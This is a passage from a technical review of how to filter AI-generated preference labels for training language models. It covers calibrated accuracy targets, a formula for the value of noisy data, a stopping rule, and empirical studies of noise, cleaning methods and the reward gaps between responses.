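With 500 labels, even the highest band fails the exact bound, because 2 of its 50 pairs are errors and the limit is 1. The band is in fact 96% correct, but 50 pairs are too few to prove that it is at least 90% correct. For a pool of 100,000 pairs, increasing the labels from 500 to 2,000 would then add about 20,000 training pairs, which is usually worth the price of 1,500 extra annotations.

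SCOPE needs fewer calibration pairs to reach its full coverage. Badshah and colleagues varied the calibration set from 50 to 1,000 pairs. In eleven of twelve cases, coverage with 200 pairs was within 10% of its value with 1,000. With 50 pairs, the average error rate was only 5.7–7.6%, because a margin of one error is large relative to a sample that small. For Qwen2.5-7B on Chatbot Arena, coverage rose from 26% with 50 pairs to 43% with 1,000.

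Errors in the trusted labels also limit which targets can be met. If a share $q$ of them is flipped at random, a kept set with a true error rate $e$ appears to have a rate of $q + (1-2q)e$. With 5% flipped, the true rate must be below 5.6% to appear below 10%. With 10% flipped, even a set with no errors appears to have 10% errors, so a 90% target cannot be met.

When Badshah and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in their calibration sets, the kept labels had true error rates of 4.6–5.6%, and the coverage of Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench fell from 55% to 15%. With 10% flipped, coverage fell to 2%. Random annotator mistakes therefore make the filter too strict. Because annotators often disagree, single annotations are a poor basis for calibration. Spending the same budget on several annotations per pair gives a smaller calibration set that can certify a higher target accuracy.

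## How much data to give up for accuracy

A developer can use a calibration set to find the cutoff for any target accuracy, but still has to choose the target. If labelling errors are random, a moderate target usually works best, because a strict filter loses more information by discarding correct labels than it gains by removing wrong ones. In the example pool, a kept set with 85% precision is more useful than one with 90% or 96%. Some filtering also helped in most experiments, although the best amount varied. A higher target is justified when the pool is large or errors are especially harmful.

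### What each training set is worth

By the rule derived earlier, $n$ pairs with a share ε of labels flipped at random are worth about $n(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ clean pairs. For a filter that keeps $K$ pairs with precision $p$, the value is

$$V = K(2p-1)^2$$

| Pairs kept | Precision | $(2p-1)^2$ | Worth in clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 96% | 0.846 | 8,464 |
| 40,000 | 90% | 0.640 | 25,600 |
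| 60,000 | 85% | 0.490 | 29,400 |
| 100,000 | 75% | 0.250 | 25,000 |

The best choice is to keep 60,000 pairs, which are worth 18% more than the unfiltered pool. Cutting the set to 40,000 pairs raises precision to 90%, but that set is worth only 2% more than the unfiltered pool. The highest band has almost no errors but is worth about a third as much as the whole pool, which includes 25,000 wrong labels.

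Setting the accuracy target too high reduces the value of the filtered set more than setting it too low. If accuracy is uniform within each band, an 80% target keeps 75,000 pairs, which are worth as much as 27,000 clean ones, or 8% less than the best set. A 90% target falls 13% short of the best set's value, and a 95% target, which keeps only about 11,400 pairs, falls 69% short.

The formula also limits how much any filter can usefully discard. A kept set with no errors is worth its own size, so filtering can help only if coverage exceeds $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, where ε is the error rate of the unfiltered pool. That minimum is 25% for the example pool, 64% for a pool with 10% errors and 81% for one with 5%.

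*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a different formula, the TH-Score, which multiplies the percentage of data in a confidence range by $e^{\text{accuracy}-0.5}-1$. The four sets in the table score 5.8, 19.7, 25.1 and 28.4, which favours keeping everything, a different answer from the one $V$ gives. The TH-Score grows almost in proportion to accuracy above chance, while $V$ grows with the square of that quantity and so penalises errors more.

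### When to stop admitting pairs

The formula for $V$ leads to a simple stopping rule, which is a calculation from that formula and not a published result. Count each correct label as +1 and each wrong one as −1. The kept set's total is $K(2p-1)$, and $V$ is the square of that total divided by $K$. Adding $k$ pairs with accuracy $q$ changes the value to

$$V_{\text{new}} = \frac{\big(K(2p-1) + k(2q-1)\big)^2}{K+k}$$

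If $k$ is small compared with $K$, the change is about $k(2p-1)\big[2(2q-1)-(2p-1)\big]$. This is positive when

$$2q-1 > \tfrac{1}{2}(2p-1), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad q > \frac{p}{2}+\frac{1}{4}$$

The developer should keep adding bands of pairs as long as the next band's $2q-1$, where $q$ is its label accuracy, exceeds half the average $2q-1$ of the pairs already kept. In the example pool, the highest band has 96% precision, so the next band needs an accuracy above 73%. Its accuracy is 88%, so the developer adds it. The kept set's precision is then 90% and the requirement falls to 70%, which the middle band meets with 75%. Adding that band lowers precision to 85% and the requirement to 67.5%. The developer stops there because the low band is only 60% accurate.

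Because $p$ cannot exceed 1, the required accuracy never exceeds 75%. Under the rule's assumptions, a developer should never discard a label with more than a 75% chance of being correct, however clean the rest of the set is.

The accuracy $q$ is that of the next pairs in the ranking, so the developer has to estimate it from the calibration pairs just below the current cutoff. If 70 out of 100 such pairs are correct, the estimate of 70% has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. For a large band, comparing $V$ before and after adding the whole band is safer, because many weak labels can together be worth having. Even so, adding the whole low band would be better than stopping at 60,000 pairs only if the band contained more than 315,000 pairs.

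The rule assumes that every kept pair has equal weight in training, that errors are independent, and that all pairs are equally informative. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) states the underlying formula for classification with two possible labels, where labels are flipped at random regardless of the example and the loss corrects for the flips. Its training experiments added noise to text for translation and language modelling, so they do not test the formula on preference pairs.

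Real judges violate the independence assumption. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with near zero for independent errors, and that the judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation among six frontier judges barely changed when the researchers adjusted for how hard open-weight judges found each pair, which suggests that differences in difficulty don't explain it. Errors that depend on a pair's content may not average out over many pairs, so the formula probably overvalues sets with many such errors.

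### Injected errors and confidence cutoffs

Gao and colleagues tested the trade-off directly in 2024. They trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. Using DPO, they then trained a 770-million-parameter model on pairs of its own responses, for Reddit summaries and for helpful dialogue. This gold reward model supplied the correct labels, and the researchers added errors of three kinds:

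- Random noise flips every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise draws each label from the Bradley–Terry formula after dividing the reward gap by a temperature. Most errors fall on pairs with similar scores, and a higher temperature produces more of them.
- Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each response's score and picks the higher total, which imitates an inaccurate reward model.

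They adjusted each kind to produce error rates from 5% to 50%. They measured success by how often the gold model scored the trained model's response above the starting model's.

As the error rate rose, the win rate fell slowly at first and then steeply. Below an error rate of 30%, ten more points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points, but above 40% they could lower it by 20 to 30. The formula for $V$ gives a similar curve. The trained model still won more than half the comparisons with 45% errors, but did worse than the starting model with 50%. All three kinds of noise did similar harm at the same error rate.

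Stronger regularization did not solve the problem. A larger penalty for moving away from the starting model generally did not help, and more dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) significantly lowered the win rate.

The confidence score for filtering was the gold model's reward gap, passed through the sigmoid. Each increase of 0.1 in the cutoff removed almost 20% of the data, and the removed pairs were not replaced. A cutoff of 0.8 removed over half the pairs but still improved the win rate under stochastic and Gaussian noise, on both tasks and at every error rate. At 0.99, so little data remained that performance fell in every condition.

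Filtering did not help against random flips. A cutoff of 0.5 removed nothing, so the score must have measured only how far apart the two responses were, not whether the label was correct. Removing close pairs lowers the error rate for stochastic and Gaussian errors, which are concentrated among those pairs, but not for random flips, which are equally common at every distance. A score that compared each label with the gold model's choice would have found every flip. The result therefore applies to filters based on the size of the gap, not to filters that check labels against a second judge.

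The gold model also gave the filter an unrealistic advantage, since it was used to define the correct labels, rank the pairs and score the trained models. A developer who had such a model could relabel the whole pool with it. Real confidence scores rank pairs less well, so the same cutoff would remove fewer errors per discarded pair.

Filtering helped more than it should have according to the formula. In the unfiltered pools, 10% to 40% of the pairs were mislabelled. When 10% are mislabelled, discarding more than 36% of the pairs should never help, yet the cutoff of 0.8 discarded over half and still raised the win rate. The likely reason is that pairs with a large reward gap are more informative, because the difference between the good and bad responses is clearer.

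Cai and Li (2025) reached a similar result in *Users as Annotators* with 400 simulated chatbot users, who each compared 50 pairs. A user with attentiveness η followed a reward model's preference with probability η and guessed at random the rest of the time. This user is right with probability $(1+\eta)/2$, so η equals $2q-1$ in the stopping rule. Cai and Li estimated each user's attentiveness from how often that user preferred the stronger of two models, kept the top 80% of users, and trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO.

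In one population, 80% of users had an attentiveness of 0.98 and the rest had 0.2. Applying the stopping rule removes the second group and raises $V$ by 13%. Dropping 20% of users, chosen by estimated attentiveness, raised the win rate against the untrained model from 63% to 67% on one set of prompts and from 67% to 73% on another.

In a second population, attentiveness varied smoothly around an average of 0.75. Under the rule, the developer should keep about 99% of these users, and dropping the least attentive fifth would reduce $V$ by 8%. But dropping them raised the win rate again, from 58% to 64% and from 67% to 68%. Of the shares that Cai and Li tried, keeping 80% was best for this population. A noisier population needed stricter filtering. The rule correctly implies that noisier pools need more filtering, but it led to too little filtering here, as it did for Gao and colleagues' data.

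### Removing pairs or flipping their labels

Those experiments simulated the errors. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on existing preference data, in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. The methods flag suspect pairs in four ways:

- GPT-4o scores both responses and flags the pair if the labelled loser scores higher.
- Eight reward models, trained on the dataset itself, measure the average reward gap. The method flags the 10–40% of pairs with the smallest gaps, counting negative gaps as smallest.
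- Six public reward models vote. One version flags a pair if more than half prefer the labelled loser, and another requires all six.
- Heuristics look at features such as the complexity of the prompt, or how much the prompt helps a model to predict each response.

Five methods come in two versions, one that removes the flagged pairs and one that flips their labels. The other three only remove pairs.

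The four training sets were Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues (160,800 pairs), PKU-SafeRLHF (72,996), UltraFeedback (54,825) and HelpSteer2 (8,677). UltraFeedback is the most relevant here because GPT-4 supplied its labels. Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B on each cleaned dataset with DPO and scored its responses with a separate reward model. The table gives the average reward after removal and after flipping.

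| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o | 6.11 / 5.77 | 4.19 / 3.99 | 6.93 / 5.75 | 5.66 / 5.30 |
| Reward gap | 6.33 / 5.25 | 3.89 / 4.11 | 6.48 / 6.13 | 6.53 / 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote | 6.28 / 6.84 | 4.05 / 4.02 | 3.27 / 3.20 | 5.21 / 5.37 |
| Majority vote | 7.29 / 7.01 | 4.25 / 4.03 | 8.48 / 3.18 | 6.83 / 5.46 |

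Removal gave a higher reward than flipping in 16 of 20 comparisons, including those for the heuristic that also has removal and flipping versions. Yeh and Li attribute this partly to the prompts. They read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs flagged by the majority vote and found that many of the prompts were bare greetings, vague questions or requests that lacked necessary information. Both responses to such a prompt tend to be poor, so reversing the label does not make the pair useful. Some of the flagged labels were already correct, and flipping them introduced errors.

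The stopping rule also determines how sure a developer has to be before flipping a label. Flipping a label with accuracy $q$ gives one with accuracy $1-q$, which has to meet the same requirement as any other label. If the kept set has 85% precision, labels above 67.5% accuracy should be kept, labels below 32.5% should be flipped, and the rest should be removed. One dissenting judge is seldom enough to justify a flip. If the labeller and the judge are each right 75% of the time and err independently, a label they disagree on has a 50% chance of being correct. A unanimous committee gives stronger evidence, and flipping on unanimous votes did as well as removal, beating it on two of the four datasets.

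### One judge or a committee

Removing pairs by majority vote gave the highest reward on all four datasets. Yeh and Li attribute this to the committee's diversity. They found that when GPT-4o and the committee disagreed on a pair, the two responses were usually of similar quality. When both responses were harmful, GPT-4o had to favour one and kept the pair about half the time, while the committee was more likely to remove it.

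The comparison does not isolate the effect of having more judges, because the committee consisted of top-ranked reward models while the single judge was a general-purpose model. The reward-gap method also used eight models but did worse than the vote on every dataset, probably because all eight had learned from the labels they were checking. A committee is also less independent than its size suggests. Hossain and colleagues estimated that shared errors reduced the information in the votes of ten open-weight judges to that of about 3.5 independent judges.

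The result held up fairly well in other settings. Across eight preference-training algorithms and the four datasets, majority-vote removal raised the average reward in 30 of 32 cases. With four other base models and DPO, it raised the average reward in 11 of 16 cases, and the five exceptions were all on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2, the two smallest datasets. The choice of grader also matters. When Yeh and Li scored the UltraFeedback models with another reward model, none of the 13 methods beat training on the original data.

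### How much to remove

Yeh and Li recommend removing 20–30% of the pairs, which is close to the estimated error rate of the HH-RLHF data. Their results give this advice only weak support. The average rewards for the reward-gap filter were:

| Share removed | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| 10% | 6.14 | 3.99 | 6.00 | 5.66 |
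| 20% | 5.93 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| 30% | 6.33 | 3.84 | 5.88 | 6.40 |
| 40% | 6.06 | 3.73 | 5.87 | 6.54 |

On UltraFeedback, reward fell at every removal rate, and it fell further as the rate increased. On the other datasets it rose and fell irregularly, which suggests that chance differences between training runs are as large as the effect of filtering. With a heuristic filter, reward was highest at 10% removal on three of the four datasets.

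The advice fits the benchmark's other measure better. GPT-4o compared each model with the one trained on uncleaned data on 200 prompts, and the researchers counted wins and ties together. On UltraFeedback, this win-or-tie rate was highest, at 68%, when 20% of the data was removed, although the average reward had fallen. But a rate above 50% does not prove an improvement, because two equally good models would also exceed 50% if they ever tied.

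UltraFeedback did contain pairs worth removing, since the majority vote raised its reward from 4.11 to 4.25, but the reward-gap filter apparently failed to find them. Yeh and Li had no trusted labels for measuring how many errors each method caught, so their benchmark cannot show whether a filter failed because it ranked the pairs badly or because it removed too many.

Other work also shows that the right amount of data to discard depends on the score used to filter it. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) labelled pairs with a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Filtering by the classifier's confidence shrank the dataset but barely improved precision, so the researchers kept every pair.

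*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) reports a stronger confidence score. Raising the cutoff from 0.7 to 0.95 increased the judge's accuracy on pairs from 78.7% to 86.7% and left 38% of the pairs. By the formula for $V$, the higher cutoff would still be worse for training if the lower one had kept more than 63%.

Accuracy is low when a filter keeps very few pairs, though the evidence comes from filters built for other purposes. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) selected pairs on which a general reward model disagreed with annotators from particular countries. Average accuracy was 61% when the filter kept 41% of the pairs and 46% when it kept 11%. The researchers attribute the drop to a lack of data, but the strictest setting also kept the most unusual preferences.

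In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) filtered a model's own predictions and used them to set the weights of training pairs. They tried cutoffs of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, and 0.60 gave the highest win rate in five of six tests.

No published study appears to have trained a model on preference pairs selected by a calibrated target accuracy. Badshah and colleagues checked the error rate of the verdicts that SCOPE accepted, but did not train on them. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) presents a related method that buys expert labels where an AI model is least certain. According to *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025), this method keeps the error rate of the whole dataset below a chosen level with high probability. It is designed to produce an accurate dataset for any later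 use, not a better-trained model. An experiment to fill this gap would train the same model on pairs selected from one pool at several calibrated targets, such as 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%, and repeat each run often enough to separate the effect of the target from chance.

### Pool size

If all errors are random, the best target does not depend on the size of the pool, because doubling the pool doubles the value of every set of pairs that could be kept. But more data does not remove systematic errors, so when these are present in a large pool, removing wrong labels becomes more important than keeping correct ones.

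An invented example shows how far the target can move. Suppose the judge's mistakes lean slightly towards long answers and shift the average label by 3% of the kept set's error rate. The typical error in a learned preference, measured on the scale of $2P-1$, is then roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{V} + \left(\frac{0.03\,(1-p)}{2p-1}\right)^2}$$

The first term is random error and the second is the lean. With the same four bands as before, the errors, multiplied by 100, are:

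| Pool size | 96% precision | 90% precision | 85% precision | Unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.44 | 2.01 | 1.95 | 2.50 |
| 100,000 | 1.09 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 1.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 1.51 |

The best precision target rises from 85% to 90% and then to 96% as the pool grows. Raising the target helps only if the filter removes biased labels along with the other errors. If the judge assigns high confidence to labels that favour long answers, a higher target can leave that bias in place.

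Large pools also lose less when they shrink. Aouad and colleagues found a $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve for $M$ pairs, and halving a set of 200,000 pairs lowers the curve's value by only 3%. With noisy labels, the curve is less reliable for small pools.

How strict the filter should be also depends on the compute budget. A developer with only enough compute to train on 40,000 pairs does better with the 40,000 most trusted ones, which are worth 25,600 clean pairs, than with a random 40,000, which are worth 10,000. With compute to spare, a looser target may be better. Subramanyam and colleagues cite earlier work that found diminishing returns from reusing a small clean dataset.

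### The cost of labels

AI labels are cheap, so a developer can often make up for a strict filter by labelling more pairs. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much it costs to train on a kept pair compared with generating and labelling a new one. For the example pool, $V$ divided by total cost is highest at 85% precision when the two costs are about equal. If training on a pair costs between 1.1 and 21 times as much as producing one, 90% is best, and above that 96% is best. When suitable prompts are scarce and the pool cannot grow, the stopping rule applies unchanged.

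Trusted labels are the greater expense, and higher targets need more of them. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested cutoffs for a system that accepts a judge's confident verdicts and sends the rest to GPT-6. When the cutoff came from a plain estimate, accuracy fell by more than two points in 40–50% of repeated samples, regardless of the number of labels. A rule based on a lower confidence bound reduced that share to about 5% with 96 labels. Using separate cutoffs for the two benchmarks in the data reduced it to 0.6%, so a developer with a mixed pool may do better to calibrate each kind of task separately than to raise the target for all of them.

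### The harm that an error does

In the formula, each wrong label cancels one correct label. If a wrong label instead does $h$ times as much harm as a correct one does good, the value becomes $K\big(p-h(1-p)\big)^2$, provided the bracketed expression is positive. For the example pool, 85% precision remains best until $h$ reaches about 1.7, 90% is best from there to about 5, and 96% is best beyond that.

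No one has measured $h$ for AI-labelled pairs, and it may not be highest for the most serious subjects. When *Beyond Binary Preferences* replaced training labels with random ones, the reward model's accuracy on safety comparisons stayed between 74% and 90% until all the labels were random. The researchers suggest that safety preferences give a clearer signal. A high target can still be justified for safety pairs, because a model that has learned to prefer dangerous answers may do far more damage than one that prefers dull answers.

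Im and Li suggest checking how well the model separates preferred from rejected responses before training. If it separates them well, a lower accuracy target is safer. If it separates them poorly, it needs more pairs as well as more accurate labels. Raising the target discards pairs, so it may hurt training, and Im and Li instead recommend a training loss designed for noisy labels.

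## What filtering removes besides errors

A strict cutoff removes close comparisons along with errors. Judges are usually most confident when one response is clearly better, so the remaining labels come mostly from easy pairs, and the model trains on few comparisons between two good answers. Experimental results conflict on whether large quality differences help, but most are consistent with models learning little from pairs with almost no difference or pairs in which one response is terrible.

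### Why confident labels come from easy pairs

Judges make more errors when two responses are similar in quality than when one is clearly better, as Landesberg found with GPT-5. A better judge would narrow this difference but could not remove it, because people disagree about close pairs. If 60% of people prefer response 1, a label in its favour matches a single annotator's choice 60% of the time and the majority of five annotators 68% of the time, however good the judge is. Both figures are below the 70% accuracy that the stopping rule requires when the kept set has 90% precision, so the filter removes all such pairs.

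A model can learn different things from two sets with equal precision. Suppose each set has 1,000 pairs and 90% of its labels are correct. In set A, every pair puts a correct answer against an equally clear one with a factual error. In set B, half the pairs are like that, and in the other half both answers are correct but one is clearer.

A reward model that scores correctness and clarity learns a gap of ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.20, for correctness from either set. From set B, it also learns a gap of 2.20 for clarity. In set A, the points for clarity cancel in every pair, so the model learns nothing about clarity and can only choose at random between two correct answers. The formula for $V$ still gives 640 clean pairs for both sets, because it accounts for how reliable the labels are but not for what they are about.

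### The case for large gaps

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, argue for keeping the pairs with the largest reward gaps. Most datasets record one verdict per pair, even when people disagree. If a share $p$ of people prefer the winner, an ideal loss would give the two possible verdicts weights of $p$ and $1-p$, but the usual loss gives all the weight to the winner. The paper derives the mean squared difference between the two losses:

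$$\text{MSE} = \Big[\mathrm{Var}(p) + \big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^2\Big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^2\big]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the reward gap. The first factor is small when $p$ is high and similar across pairs, which is the argument for large and consistent gaps.

The derivation multiplies two averages as if $p$ and $\Delta$ were unrelated, although the paper defines $p$ as the sigmoid of $\Delta$. For a single pair, the squared difference is $(1-p)^2\Delta^2$, which is zero at a gap of 0, peaks at a gap of about 1.3, and then falls. By this measure, pairs with moderate gaps are the worst and near-ties are harmless, so the theory does not support the filter.

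The experiments support it better. The researchers trained a reward model on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues, ranked the same pairs by reward gap, and trained a new reward model on the top 40–90%. They then used each reward model for reinforcement learning, with random subsets as a control. The table shows the share of 512 test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the one marked as preferred in the dataset.

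| Model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best large-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 64.8% | 61.5% (70% kept) | 69.9% (40% kept) |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40% kept) | 89.8% (60% kept) |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60% kept) | 75.0% (50% kept) |

With DPO on Llama-2-7B, training on the top 60% of pairs instead of all of them raised the win rate from 66.8% to 73.6%. That result is the best of several subset sizes scored on the same test prompts, so it overstates the gain over using all pairs. The comparison with random subsets is fairer because their best result was chosen the same way. Performance generally fell when less than 50–60% of the data remained, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the reward model learning an oversimplified preference.

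The study does not separate label accuracy from difficulty. When GPT-4 relabelled 512 of the pairs 12 times each, it agreed with the original label more often as the gap grew, and 83% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps. The filter therefore removed wrong labels as well as hard pairs, and either could explain the gain. Filtering barely changed the reward models' accuracy on test pairs but made their predictions more confident. Part of the improvement may have come from larger gaps, which have the same effect as a lower $\beta$.

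### Choosing pairs the model gets wrong

Filtering for a large score gap ignores what the model already knows. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* that a clear pair is of little use once the model gets it right. The DPO loss partly supports this, since the gradient weight on a correctly labelled pair falls from 0.5 at the start of training to about 0.05 when the model's implicit reward gap reaches 3.

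Their method, DOTA, ranks pairs by Preference Perplexity (PFP):

$$\text{PFP}(x,y_w,y_l) = \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

PFP is high when the model is more likely to write the losing response than the winning one. If the losing response is 20 times as probable, PFP is about 3. The score takes almost no extra compute in online training, because the model already computes both responses' probabilities as it writes them.

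The argument for PFP starts from the gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how far one pair moves the model:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \beta\,\sigma\big(s(x,y_l)-s(x,y_w)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{PFP}$$

DOTA replaces the frozen copy of the model often enough that both scores $s$ stay near zero and the sigmoid stays near one half. The researchers conclude that a higher PFP means a larger update, but the value of PFP does not determine how fast it changes with the model's parameters. They also treat the sigmoid as constant, although it is the factor that shrinks as the model learns a pair. The case for PFP therefore rests on the experiments.

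In those experiments, three models answered questions from HH-RLHF, and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model labelled the pairs. *Less is More* (2025) supplied one competing filter, which combines the reward model's gap with the trained model's own gap and gives a pair low priority if either gap is small. Each cell below gives the average score over three runs, first on tasks with objective answers and then on open-ended tasks.

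| Pairs used | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 30% | 39.3 / 57.2 | 49.4 / 69.2 | 42.9 / 69.2 |
| Large gaps (*Less is More*), 30% | 41.6 / 60.0 | 51.5 / 71.7 | 44.8 / 71.0 |
| DOTA, 30% | 42.8 / 61.9 | 52.6 / 73.0 | 45.6 / 72.9 |
| All | 42.4 / 62.0 | 52.9 / 72.7 | 45.8 / 73.7 |

Selecting pairs with large gaps still beat random selection by about 2 to 3 points, so these results don't contradict Lin and colleagues. DOTA added another 1 to 2 points and roughly matched training on all the pairs with less than a third of the compute.

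Zhang and colleagues repeated the open-ended tests with a weaker reward model, though they did not measure label accuracy. DOTA's average lead over random selection stayed at 4.1 points, so it still helped when the labels were noisier.

Selecting for high PFP is riskier in a pool with many wrong labels, because a high PFP can also mean that the model is right and the label is wrong. Suppose the model being trained would choose correctly on 70% of pairs and its errors are independent of the judge's. If 75% of the labels in the pool are correct, only 56% of the labels that the model contradicts are correct. If the pool is filtered to 90% precision, 79% of them are correct. A developer who wants hard pairs should therefore filter for correctness before selecting for difficulty.

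PFP also favours pairs with long winners. It adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response, so each extra token makes the response less probable. If the judge already favours long answers, selecting by PFP could make that bias worse.

*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safer score, which is the size of the reward model's gap between the two responses minus the size of the trained model's gap, regardless of which response each prefers. In one example, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2 and the trained model preferred the right one by 5.5. A score that rewards disagreement gives this pair 11.7 and ranks it among the most valuable, while the proposed score gives it 0.7, which is below average.

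When Huang and colleagues selected the top 10% of pairs by each score, GPT-4 agreed with the labels notably more often for the pairs chosen by their own score. Training two models on the top 40% by that score, rather than a random 40%, improved results by 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard, another test of open-ended answers. However, they did not compare easy and hard sets of equal accuracy.

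### Moderate gaps between good answers

Pairs with the largest score gaps between responses can be worse for training than pairs with small ones. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected responses from 17 open models and had Llama-3.1-70B score each from 0 to 9. They then grouped pairs by score gap and used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each group, keeping the groups the same size. Averaged over six benchmarks, the model trained on gaps of 2 or 3 scored 1.29 points higher than the one trained on gaps of 1 and 5.42 points higher than the one trained on gaps of 4 or more.

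The quality of the winner mattered more than the score gap. With the mix of gaps held constant, training on pairs whose winner scored at least 8 gave results 9.35 points higher than training on pairs whose winner scored at most 6. When the researchers added their recommendations to a training recipe one by one, choosing pairs with moderate gaps raised the average by 0.45 points, and choosing pairs with higher-scoring winners raised it by 1.36.

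The study didn't measure label accuracy, but labels are normally most accurate on pairs with large gaps, so errors are unlikely to explain the poor results at gaps of 4 or more. It is therefore the best evidence that difficulty matters separately from accuracy. Another possible cause is that pairs with large gaps often match a strong model's answer with a weak model's, and the trained model may learn to recognise which model wrote an answer instead of which answer is better. In a related test, performance collapsed when every winner came from another model and every loser from the model being trained.

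Sampling many responses to one prompt gives closer control over the gap. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, drew 200 responses per prompt and scored them with a reward model. They picked seven responses from each distribution of scores and trained a separate model with DPO on each of the 21 possible pairings. These are some of the win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

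| Loser's position among the 200 scores | Winner: average | Winner: 2 SD above average | Winner: highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 37.7% | 42.6% | 43.1% |
| 2 SD below average | 38.8% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
| Average | – | 47.8% | 47.7% |
| 2 SD above average | – | – | 25.9% |

With the highest-scoring response as the winner, replacing the lowest-scoring response as the loser with one 2 standard deviations below average raised the win rate by 5.0 points for one model and by 0.7 to 3.7 points for the other three. A loser of average quality did almost as well for that model, so the exact gap in quality between winner and loser mattered little as long as it was neither tiny nor extreme.

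The results also support *AIR* on the importance of the winner's quality. With a gap of 2 SD, the win rate was 38.8% when the winner was average and 47.8% when it was 2 SD above average. Pairing the best response with the worst gave the lowest training loss but not the highest win rate, which Xiao and colleagues see as a sign of overfitting. The study provides no evidence about label errors, since the labels and the gaps came from the same reward model.

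*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) got a different result. The researchers divided UltraFeedback into three groups by score gap, sampled 5,000 pairs from each, and trained Llama-3-8B on each sample with DPO. Performance fell as the gap shrank. This result may conflict with *AIR* less than it seems. About half the pairs in UltraFeedback differ by less than 1.5 points, so the group with the largest gaps probably included many that *AIR* would count as moderate. The gaps came from AI ratings, so the small-gap group probably also had more wrong labels.

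Training settings can also change which pairs work best. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduce earlier results in which, at $\beta$ = 0.1, training on pairs with small gaps gave a win rate of 43% and training on pairs with large gaps gave 7%. At $\beta$ = 0.5, the win rates were 33% and 31%. They explain that a larger $\beta$ makes the gradient vanish sooner on pairs the model already ranks correctly, so the loss itself filters out easy pairs. A gap cutoff from another study may not work for a developer, because the best value depends on the rating scale, the source of the responses and $\beta$.

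These results weaken the case for using only the highest confidence band of a filtered pool. If that band consists largely of good answers paired with terrible ones, a model may learn more per pair from the next band, despite its lower precision. A developer can check for such pairs by looking at the scores of the rejected answers in each band.

### Close calls on which people differ

Some pairs are hard to label because the better answer is hard to identify, and others because people want different things. In the summary data that Gooding and Mansoor used, 22 annotators compared two summaries of a post about a road trip and split 11 to 11, so no judge could label that pair correctly for everyone.

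A reward model trained only on pairs with high agreement can miss qualities that are harder to judge. Besides the low-agreement set described earlier, Gooding and Mansoor built three sets of 2,000 comparisons: one with the highest agreement, one with a balanced range of agreement, and one chosen at random. The reward model trained on the balanced set was the most accurate. Gooding and Mansoor also compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

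| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

High agreement was best for factual consistency, which annotators can check against the source, while the balanced range was best for coherence and relevance, where experts and non-experts often disagree. When the researchers used the reward models to train a small summarizer, the balanced set again scored best on word overlap with reference summaries.

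The differences may be partly due to chance. The random set had a similar range of agreement to the balanced one, yet its correlation with factual consistency was twice as high. The study also covers only one task, uses only human labels, and does not separate label noise from difficulty. Still, it suggests that discarding all contested pairs hurts results, and that training only on contested pairs hurts them much more.

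### What a single cutoff does to topics and users

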